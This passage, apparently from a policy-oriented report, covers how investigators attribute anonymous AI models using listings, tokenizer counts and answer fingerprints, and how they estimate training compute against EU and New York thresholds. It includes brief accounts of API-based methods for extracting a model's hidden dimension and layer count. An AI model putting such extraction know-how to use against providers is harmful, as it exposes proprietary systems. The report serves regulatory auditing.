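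Xi already knew each answer and checked whether the listing agreed with it, so the result does not show an accuracy of seven or nine out of ten. A blind test would have started with the listing and searched the whole catalogue, where many models may share a context window. Most of the saved records also named the true model or hinted at it. A sample of verifiable releases probably over-represents developers who weren't trying very hard to hide.

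The check does support the protocol's first step. Developers who release models anonymously seem to list their settings truthfully, so a saved listing is a sound basis for comparison.

### How precise an attribution can be

Xi grades his conclusions by how specific they are. The broadest level is the family, such as Zhipu's GLM. A family contains version lines, such as GLM-5.3, and a version line contains variants, such as Flash. The most specific level is the checkpoint, one saved copy of the model's weights.

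Token counts can establish the family and sometimes the generation. They couldn't distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, because the two share a tokenizer. Xi inferred the version line from the settings, which is less reliable because a developer could run an older model with its newest settings. He made no prediction about the variant. Investigators can rarely establish the checkpoint from outside.

The exact variant can matter a great deal for a registration duty. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters according to TechNode, has a different architecture from earlier models in its generation, so it was a new model rather than GLM-5.3 under a codename. An investigator who had identified the anonymous model only as part of the "GLM-5.3 line" couldn't have said whether it was a model Zhipu had already launched or a new one that might need its own notification. The best public hint that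 it was new was its ability to accept images and video, which had also kept it from matching GLM-5.3.

Most of the evidence is missing for Big Pickle, OpenCode's long-running anonymous model. Docker's *OpenCode Zen*, a guide to using OpenCode's service, describes it only as a "free stealth model", and OpenCode lists it by codename. Its context window is 200,000 tokens, the same as GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Xi considered GLM-5.2, which some people had suspected, less likely because that model's window is a million tokens, but did not rule it out.

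He could not run the token test because the service didn't give him usable counts. His verdict, which he archived on 24 August, was that GLM-5 or GLM-5.1 fitted best, with low to medium confidence. This lead is worth keeping on file, but it rests on one number in a listing and wouldn't justify naming Zhipu as the developer. For any claim more specific than the family, the result is "cannot attribute".

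Xi declined to attribute Aurora, another anonymous model, to any developer because his only evidence was its context window of 128,000 tokens, which many models shared. Declining is right in such a case, because an investigator who must always choose the closest candidate will name a developer even when the true one isn't on the list.

### Where the protocol is weak

The protocol has succeeded in one blind test, which its designer also ran and scored. Chen's work is an independent check on the token counts, but nobody has published a comparable trial of all four stages on a larger group of anonymous models. All the cases so far were free previews of models that their developers expected to claim eventually. The protocol may do worse on a paid service whose operator intends to stay anonymous.

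This method's accuracy is also hard to measure, because investigators can check an attribution only if the developer or the platform discloses the model's identity. If neither does so for Big Pickle, nobody will be able to check Xi's prediction. Estimates of accuracy will therefore leave out the models that remain anonymous, which may well be the hardest to identify.

An operator can falsify listings and token counts, so a match deserves less trust when the operator has a reason to mislead.

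The protocol also depends on the developer having already released a public model. Without one, the developer has no entry in the catalogue and no known tokenizer. If it has built its own tokenizer, every comparison should fail, and the investigator will learn only that the model doesn't closely resemble the candidates. If it has adopted a published tokenizer, the test may strongly implicate the wrong company. New developers are also among the most likely to miss a filing through inexperience, so the method is weakest on a group that a regulator would particularly want to find.

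## Identifying a model from its answers

Where a service reports no usable token counts, as with Big Pickle, an investigator can still collect the model's answers, because even trivial replies show patterns that differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tended to answer 47.

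An investigator turns such habits into a fingerprint by choosing questions that models tend to answer differently, asking them of many known models, and storing each model's answers as its profile. The investigator then asks the unknown model the same questions and looks for the profile that best matches its answers. Some researchers compare the answers with a formula, while others train a classifier, a program that learns from examples which answers belong to which model.

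Parikh uses a formula simple enough to check by hand. His questions have the form "Name a bird. Reply with one word only", and his profiles hold up to eight answers to each question from each of 94 models. For every answer the unknown model gives, each known model receives a score of

log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)],

where n is the number of times the known model gave that answer in its profile, N is the number of answers in its profile for that question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The model with the highest total is the match.

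Suppose V is 20 and the unknown model gives "petrichor", the scent of rain on dry soil, when asked to name a smell. A model that gave this answer in six of its eight profiled answers receives log(6.1/10), while a model that never gave it receives log(0.1/10). This one answer favors the first model over the second by a factor of 61. The added 0.1 keeps a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out.

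Parikh picked the exact model 54.5% of the time with ten answers and 92.5% of the time with 40. He also tested ten of the models on a different host under code names, using nearly all of his 96 questions, and identified all ten. Accuracy fell by up to 16 percentage points when he gave the models a system prompt with a made-up persona, which matters because anonymous models often have hidden instructions.

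### What the accuracy figures measure

Published accuracy figures can look alike even though the tasks behind them differ greatly in difficulty.

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried to identify the model inside an application without knowing its system prompt or settings. They needed questions whose answers vary between models but stay much the same when one model runs under different settings. They started with about 50 candidates, including questions about the model's origin, sentences in mixed languages, and harmful requests, which models tend to refuse in characteristic wording. They then searched for the eight that worked best together. They trained a classifier on answers collected under 75 settings per model and tested it with system prompts not used in training. The classifier did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it confused with another company's fine-tuned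 version of the same model. The 42 models they covered date from 2024 or earlier, so the original classifier is now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still use the method with newer reference models.

Bruckner checks whether a service runs the model it claims to. He gives each model ten small tasks in four languages, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, and records how often each answer comes up. He measures the distance between two models' answer distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The service passes if its distance from a trusted copy of the claimed model is below a threshold.

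A stricter threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. Bruckner reports that the two error rates are equal at 7.3%, which is good enough for checking one claim but poor for a search. An investigator who compared an unknown model with all 165 of Bruckner's references would expect about a dozen false matches. Bruckner also had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning he couldn't switch off, including some developers' flagship models.

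In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the French government body PEReN, attempted a harder task, which was to let a regulator recognise both a model and its configuration, such as its system prompt or temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are). They asked each model for a random sequence of 500 symbols made from two words or digits, then applied the statistical tests that cryptographers use to check random-number generators. Models are bad at producing random sequences, and their sequences deviate from randomness in different ways depending on the configuration. The method seldom named the wrong base model, and most of its mistakes confused two configurations of the same model.

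The first version of the FLIPS paper reported 96% accuracy from eight queries, a figure Parikh also quotes. Richardeau and colleagues have since withdrawn that result because their code had filled gaps in the test data with averages that revealed the correct answer. Without this leak, the original method scored 24.6%. The 77% in the table below comes from a redesigned method that uses four times as many queries.

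*InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) examines whether someone could rig a leaderboard like Arena by recognising a particular model's answers and voting for them. Cho and Kim trained a separate detector for each of three target models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. To make the training difficult, they taught a small model to imitate the target, then blended the imitator with the original small model to produce imitations of varying quality. The detector learned to score the target's real answers above these imitations and other models' answers. Each test gave the detector two answers to the same question, one of them always from the target, so guessing would have been right half the time.

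| Method | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Choose the model from a list, using eight questions | 42 | 95.3% correct |
| Parikh | Choose the model from a list, using 40 one-word answers | 94 | 92.5% correct |
| Bruckner | Check a claimed identity, using ten tasks in four languages | 165 | 7.3% equal error rate |
| Richardeau and colleagues | Choose the model and its configuration, using 32 sequences | 237 configurations of 25 models | 77% correct |
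| Cho and Kim | Pick the target's answer from a pair | 3 targets in a pool of 12 | 89% to 100% correct |

### When the model is not on the list

Most of these results come from closed-set identification, in which the right answer is always among the known models. In open-set identification, the method must also recognise when a model is not one of them. New, unregistered models and most anonymous releases are open-set cases, because nobody outside the developer has had a chance to profile them. Parikh's closed-set method assigns an unfamiliar model to its nearest relative, and he hasn't tested any way of rejecting a bad match.

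The nearest relative may at least come from the same developer. Bruckner tested this by removing each model's family label in turn and guessing it from the model's nearest neighbour. He was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. He recovered 83% of the GLM models but only 58% of the Claude models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell among Alibaba's Qwen models. So did an Nvidia model built on Meta's Llama, probably because heavy further training had overwritten the answer patterns it inherited from Llama. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a similar weakness in LLMmap, which ranked the true parent first for only five of 22 derived models and among the top three for 11.

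Recognising that a model is new is a separate problem, and the evidence on it is mixed. Pasquini and colleagues added a check for unfamiliar models that was correct about 82% of the time. Richardeau and colleagues hid a tenth of their configurations from the system and found that it flagged 41% of the hidden ones, and that 23% of its flags were correct. At those rates, if 96 of 1,000 tests involved unfamiliar configurations, the system would raise roughly 170 flags, of which about 40 would be correct.

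The FLIPS result probably understates how well the method would detect a completely new model, because most of the hidden configurations closely resembled a known one, such as the same model with a different system prompt. The detector did clearly better when every hidden configuration differed from the known ones in at least two respects. But a new version of a familiar model, which may need its own notification, can also closely resemble a known configuration.

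Xi asked two such versions, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, each of LLMmap's eight questions three times. In 14 of the 16 model-question pairs, the answers differed between repetitions. The models' refusals and answer formats didn't distinguish them either, and both identified themselves as GLM by Z.ai. The Flash version gave its context window as 128,000 tokens, about a tenth of the true size.

This test is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because a model's answers normally vary and LLMmap's classifier is designed to find patterns beneath the variation. But the classifier's training data end before July 2024 and include almost no models from Chinese developers, so investigators can't just reuse it on recent models. New profiles of those models might work better. Using one answer to each of his 96 questions, Parikh identified the exact model 98.4% of the time across his panel,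 which includes both GLM models. That average could still hide some confusion between two particular models.

The most practical response to the open-set problem is to profile an anonymous model while it is available, then use that profile as the known reference for each new launch. Bruckner spent an average of 21 cents per model collecting answers. Parikh found that the favourite answers of 14 models still matched on 89% of questions after periods of weeks to three months. A failed match wouldn't show that the models were unrelated, because changes between the preview and the launch could spoil the comparison and developers can deliberately resist fingerprinting.

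### What a model says about itself

A model's own statement about who developed it is among the weakest evidence of its origin. The developer can suppress such statements, as Ox Alpha's users found, and a model that names a developer may name the wrong one.

Pasquini and colleagues collected examples of 2024 models misidentifying themselves. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind, and SOLAR, from the Korean company Upstage, identified itself as GPT-3. The researchers attribute most such errors to training on text written by other companies' models, typically OpenAI's. If that text contains sentences like "I am ChatGPT", the new model can learn to repeat them. Such errors have continued, and Xi notes that some copies of GLM running on users' own machines identified themselves as Claude.

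A false statement can still help to identify a model that makes it consistently. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so the question "Who created you?" helped to tell them apart. The investigator should compare the reply with those of known models, like any other answer in a fingerprint, instead of believing it.

### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026 without a named developer. The model was free, and its listing advertised a trillion parameters and a context window of up to a million tokens. Within days, many developers suspected it was V4, the next big model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Baptista (2026) reported the speculation for Reuters on 18 March in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*.

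Chinese media had said DeepSeek's V4 could arrive as early as April, and Hunter Alpha's advertised size and context window resembled what they expected of V4. In Reuters' tests, Hunter Alpha described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese". It gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave. When Reuters asked who had made it, it answered, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length."

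Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer who had analysed the model, thought the way it reasoned was probably the strongest sign. "Reasoning style is hard to disguise," he told Baptista, because it tends to reflect how a developer trained the model. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. He thought Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, because its token-related behaviour and some of its architectural patterns differed from those of DeepSeek's existing systems.

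Ozkul was right. The same day, Xiaomi disclosed that Hunter Alpha was "an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro", its new model for running AI agents. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, leads the Xiaomi team, according to a later Reuters report carried by The Standard.

The observers had noticed real features of the model, but they made the mistake of checking only whether these fitted DeepSeek, not how well they fitted other developers. Any Chinese developer might train a model mainly in Chinese. Free access is normal for an anonymous preview. Xi's catalogue search for Ox Alpha later showed that million-token context windows were not distinctive either. Companies that train models at around the same time can easily have the same cutoff date, and models often get their own cutoff wrong.

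Reasoning style was a better clue, but it can spread from one company's models to another's when developers train on each other's outputs or hire each other's staff. Luo had worked on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which may explain the resemblance, though nobody has shown this.

The V4 specifications that Hunter Alpha matched were rumours. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published when DeepSeek released the model on 24 April, gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the Pro version and 284 billion for the Flash version. Both had the million-token context window, but neither had Hunter Alpha's trillion parameters.

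Ozkul's evidence had limits too, since DeepSeek could have changed its tokenizer or architecture for V4. But he compared Hunter Alpha with models he could test, and he only rejected DeepSeek; Baptista's report doesn't mention him proposing another developer. A response fingerprint might not have led to Xiaomi either, because Bruckner's method would have pointed to Alibaba if MiMo-V2-Pro had the same response patterns as the later MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

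### Models sold under another name

A service that names its model may also name the wrong one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial sellers of API access, which offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 such sellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models from each of three popular sellers, using LLMmap with an updated list of reference models. In 11 of the 24 tests (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised.

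In seven of the 11 failures, the best match was another model from the same company. For example, one seller's version of DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. In the other four, the answers resembled a rival's model. Two sellers' versions of GPT-5 came closest to GLM-4-9B, a small model from Zhipu. Another case was a seller's GPT-4o-mini, which resembled a small Qwen model, and the same seller's DeepSeek chat model resembled Google's Gemma 2.

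Some of those matches were loose. The official GPT-5 had an average distance of 13 from its reference profile, while the two suspect versions were 21 and 24 away from GLM-4-9B. The sellers may have been using a model that wasn't on the list, and GLM-4-9B was only the closest match available. The suspect versions would still have failed the check, but the match would be weak evidence that the sellers were using Zhipu's model.

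Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap in a controlled trial with three honest services and three that used substituted models. It wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. If those rates applied to the real sellers, fewer than one of the 24 services would have failed by mistake on average. But the trial was easier than the real audit because the researchers knew the substitutes in advance and had profiles of them.

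All three sellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model in fingerprint tests, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not as proof.

Substitution seems much rarer on a mainstream gateway. Parikh tested 96 services on OpenRouter and found that 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the other four was a fairly clear case of substitution. The service was listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4, its reported token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly, and it usually identified itself as Gemma 4. This self-identification was useful because two independent measurements agreed with it. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not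 address the token counts.

Companies that sell a model under their own brand are the more important cases for a registration duty. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own and has not named a base model for it. Bruckner found that its answers were as close to those of Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 235B as two samples from a single model typically are. Parikh used different questions and found that each model was the other's closest match. He warns that this doesn't prove one came from the other, and Palmyra X5 also appears to receive extra hidden text that could affect its answers. But an investigator who relied on the brand alone might attribute to Writer training compute that Alibaba had used.

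## Judging whether a model crosses a legal threshold

Knowing who made a model doesn't show that its developer had to file anything. The EU's duty to notify starts at 10^25 FLOP of training compute and New York's duty at 10^26, but a model's answers and settings don't reveal how much compute went into it. Developers know the figure, and Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they could publish it right away. Until they do, outsiders have to estimate it.

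In the EU, the model must also be general-purpose. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. Almost any candidate for a frontier model will pass this test, so the dispute will usually be about compute.

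### Two ways to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model needs only its size and the amount of text it learned from:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the work each parameter does. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes two operations plus four.

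Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of parameters but use only a few of them for each token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, according to *Estimation*, a guide to how the research organisation Epoch AI fills in its database of AI models.

GLM-5.3-Flash, formerly Ox Alpha, uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about 6 × 18 billion, or 1.1 × 10^11, FLOP per token, so the model would need about 93 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The highest token count in the Commission's worked examples is 36 trillion, which would put GLM-5.3-Flash at about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold. An investigator who used all 320 billion parameters in the formula would calculate that the model reached the threshold after only 5 trillion tokens, and would probably reach the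 wrong conclusion.

The other standard estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of peak it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Dividing 10^25 by this number gives 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would get through them in 29 days. New York's threshold would take the same cluster about 290 days, or a cluster of 100,000 chips 29 days.

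This estimate is uncertain mainly because developers often don't report U. Epoch AI puts U at 30% to 50% for large training runs, so the 29 days could be anywhere from 23 to 39. The number format also matters, because chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. For a small medical model trained on a single chip for a week, one of Epoch AI's examples, not knowing the number format could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI therefore prefers the estimate based on model size and training data when it has enough information for both methods.

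When a developer has published enough for both calculations, an investigator should still do both. If the hardware estimate is several times higher than the estimate based on the token count, the published count may cover only the first stage of training.

### Inferring size when the developer doesn't publish it

Developers of closed models usually publish none of these inputs. Researchers have found several ways to estimate a model's size from outside, but none reveals the number of training tokens.

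The traditional clues to a model's size are its speed and price. A chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to generate a token, so a model with fewer of them can generally run faster on the same hardware. It also costs less to run, and a company is unlikely to sell access below cost for long. But an outsider doesn't know which chips the company uses, how many users it serves at once or how far it has compressed the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more.

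Old comparisons also go out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that hardware can get faster at running models by far more than its raw computing speed suggests. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. A fast, cheap model may therefore be a large one running on newer hardware. Price doesn't help in judging most anonymous previews, because they are free.

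#### Testing what a model remembers

Li's own method uses rare facts, such as the year an obscure museum opened. A model can't work out these facts as it could a sum. It has to store them in its parameters, and a larger model has room for more of them.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and put them to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. (He later dropped 89 questions as ambiguous.) The results fit a straight line:

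A = α log₁₀ N + β,

where A is the share of correct answers and N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures A and solves for N.

When he left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the actual size, and 72% were within a factor of two. His 90% range extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so his central estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The true uncertainty at that size is probably greater, because only two of his calibration models had more than a trillion parameters.

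A small change in the score greatly changes the estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 71.1% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 61.9%, so the estimate fell from 892 billion parameters to 236 billion. Opus 4.8 refuses to answer much more often, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so Li doesn't believe the later model is smaller. He treats the estimate as a minimum for models that refuse often.

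*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead tests famous texts, which nearly every developer will have included in the training data. Nikolić gives the model fragments of 37 works, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and estimates its size from how often it supplies the correct next word. In tests on 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

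The estimates were much less accurate for mixture-of-experts models, and Nikolić claims only a lower bound for them. The bound was valid for all 16 that he tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. It was lowest for MiMo-V2-Pro, formerly Hunter Alpha, which has a trillion parameters but a lower bound of only 111 billion.

The two methods can give very different figures for the same closed model. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion parameters, while Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion. Both could be right, because a lower bound only excludes smaller sizes. But an investigator who read only one of these papers would be misled about how much anyone outside OpenAI knows about the model's size.

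#### Measuring the architecture through the API

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took a more direct route by measuring the hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers a model uses internally to represent each token.

Before choosing its next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. There may be 100,000 scores, but the model calculates all of them from a list of, say, 4,096 numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension. Someone can measure it by collecting the full set of scores for more than 4,096 prompts, because the sets after the first 4,096 will be combinations of the earlier ones.

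APIs didn't return all the scores, but some let users raise or lower a chosen token's score and see how the top token's probability changed. The researchers could reconstruct the full set of scores by repeating this for each token. Most commercial providers have since removed that control and now reveal at most the probability of the token the model chose, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

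Ellis and colleagues found a way to work with the little that remains. They send thousands of meaningless prompts that mix scripts and symbols, which makes the next token hard to predict. They repeat each prompt up to a million times, until many prompts have produced the same set of tokens, and then analyse those tokens' probabilities much as Carlini's team did. To estimate the number of layers, they time the model's response to prompts of increasing length, using the relation

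T ≈ βLℓ²d + α,

where T is the response time, L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt, d is the hidden dimension, and α and β come from models of known size.

Estimates of the hidden dimension of 32 open models had an average error of 23%. For models with at least three billion parameters, estimates of total size had an average error of about 53% when the true hidden dimension was known and about 65% when it was also estimated.

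These figures look better than Li's, but the largest model the researchers tested had 30 billion parameters, and they say they have not tested the timing step on commercial-style deployments of mixture-of-experts models. The method also needs a median of 4 × 10^11 tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens.

The timing formula may also fail on some frontier models, because it assumes that response time grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists measurements from September 2026 in which response time grew this way for GPT-5.6 but almost in proportion to prompt length for Claude 5 models.

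#### From size to compute

Even a good estimate of a model's size leaves its compute very uncertain. Li found that knowledge of rare facts follows a mixture-of-experts model's total size more closely than its active size, but the compute formula needs the active size, and the ratio between the two varies a lot. Among the models Nikolić tested, one version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 has 47 billion active parameters out of 300 billion, about one in six, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 3 billion out of 80 billion, about one in 27.

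Suppose Li's method estimates that a closed model has a trillion parameters, with a range from 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. Suppose also that the model uses between 1/27 and 1/6 of them at a time, and that its developer trained it on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Middle values give about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. The lowest values give about 10^24 FLOP and the highest about 1.3 × 10^26. This exaggerates the realistic range, because all three quantities are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. But the range would have to be far narrower before the central estimate could support a claim that the developer should have notified the Commission.

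### Using benchmark scores as a substitute

An outsider can run a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, on any model that accepts prompts. For an anonymous release, the score may be the best evidence available.

Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer publishes almost nothing about its design, data or hardware. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute it knows, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. It checks the results by leaving out some of the scores, and adds whatever it knows about the developer's computing resources.

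Epoch AI labels every entry in its database with a confidence level. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Epoch's guide has no fixed label for estimates from benchmarks, but they would rarely deserve better than "Likely" because so much is unknown.

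Scores are more useful for deciding which models to examine. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it looked for models that scored at least as high as the weakest of three it knew were above that threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It also searched two China-focused leaderboards for models that beat others known to be just below the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B. It then estimated the compute of each model it found. The same cut-off would now catch many small models, because developers can match GPT-4's scores with far less compute.

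#### Why the link is loosening

Better algorithms are one reason that estimates of compute based on benchmark scores can be wrong. Li gives the example of a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters that matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on general benchmarks. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the newer one needed a tenth of the compute. An investigator who used a curve relating scores to compute for 2023 models would overestimate the newer model's compute tenfold. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better.

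Tests of rare facts don't seem to have this problem. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear improvement over time in how many rare facts a model of a given size could recall. His test should therefore stay accurate longer than a test of reasoning, although it measures size and not compute.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, further weakens the link between scores and training compute. The distilled model can score well because another developer, or another team at the same company, has already done the compute-intensive training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, can greatly improve scores in areas such as mathematics and coding without improving other skills as much. A model that reasons at length before answering uses extra compute on each question,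 so its score can change depending on how long its developer lets it reason, even though its training compute stays the same.

Anthropic's 2026 releases are evidence that the link between training compute and capability has become weak. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, discusses a company statement that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Another user replied that the wording leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, a model can be among the best in the world and still fall below New York's threshold.

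A very large model can also perform worse than a smaller one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A coding benchmark would have put the two models in the wrong order by size.

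Anthropic's statement is also some reason to doubt forecasts of how many models will pass the higher threshold. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and extended past trends to project about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The real number may be lower if leading developers are getting frontier results from smaller training runs. The projection also leaves out hidden models, since it counts only announced ones whose compute Epoch AI can estimate.

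### What the EU counts as training compute

An investigator also has to follow the law's rules on what to count. The European Commission's guidelines say that a provider should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not public | Yes, including data the provider throws away |
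| Earlier training of a model whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, safety tests and failed experiments | No |

These rules treat the four causes of the loosening link differently. Compute spent on research that leads to a better algorithm doesn't count, so an efficient model has a lower legal total. Distillation counts only in part. If a company generates 100 private answers with a strong model and trains a smaller one on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, but not the compute used to train the strong model.

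Most of the compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold. The guidelines' annex on compute doesn't name reinforcement learning, but it includes all computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The attempts the model learns from also seem to qualify as private training data, so the compute for generating them should count. The 6 × P × D formula leaves these attempts out if D covers only the initial training text. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, so a model with 18 billion active parameters that produced 10 trillion tokens of attempts would add 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the parameter updates.

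Compute spent answering users doesn't count toward the threshold, because it comes after training. A high score that depends on long reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model is over it.

#### When several versions count as one model

The European Commission treats a large initial training run, and everything the same provider later builds on it, as a single model. A new name or version number may therefore not create a new duty to notify, but the compute used for later versions still counts toward the model's total. If a provider uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the initial run and then 2 × 10^24 for improvements over the following year, the model crosses the threshold during that year, and the provider has to notify the Commission then.

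The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a different company that adapts the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to do so. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP of further training to become a provider. Most companies that sell an adapted model under their own brand will use far less.

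#### The allowance for honest error

The European Commission lets providers estimate their total compute by any method they believe to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed error. Even if an outsider worked out that the true total was 1.1 × 10^25, that wouldn't show that the company had ignored the rules.

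The guidelines are the right starting point for an investigator because the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. They aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

### Designation without a compute estimate

The Commission can also bring a model under the EU's systemic-risk rules without knowing its training compute. Under Article 52, it may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include benchmark results and the number of users, as well as size and compute.

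Designating models by capability suits the evidence that outsiders can collect. They may be unable to tell whether a model took 5 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but they can show that it performs as well as the best models on a wide range of tests. An efficient model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also be designated on this basis.

If the European Commission designates a model for its capabilities, that doesn't prove the provider missed a filing. Under the 2025 guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify, unless the Commission adds other indicators through a delegated act. The provider's extra obligations begin on the day it learns of the designation. If a model passes the compute threshold and the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the obligations date from when the model passed the threshold, and the Commission can fine the provider for the missing notification.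 The provider of a model designated for its capabilities can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons.

The Commission doesn't seem in a hurry to develop the capability criteria. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note seen by MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks set aside.

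### How close to the threshold each method can work

An estimate is convincing only if its whole error range is on one side of the threshold. The central estimate must exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to put the whole range above 10^25 if the method is accurate within a factor of three, 10^26 if within a factor of ten, and 3.1 × 10^26 if within a factor of 31. The last column below covers models within a factor of two of the threshold.

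| Method | Typical error | Could it settle a close case? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own count | 30% under the EU's guidelines | Usually, but the provider and the Commission may be the only ones who see it |
| Published active size and token count | Within 3 times | Sometimes, if the figures cover every stage of training |
| Published chips and training time | Within 3 times; more if the number format is unknown | Seldom, unless the developer also reports the share of peak speed |
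| Speed and price | 2 times or more, for size only | No |
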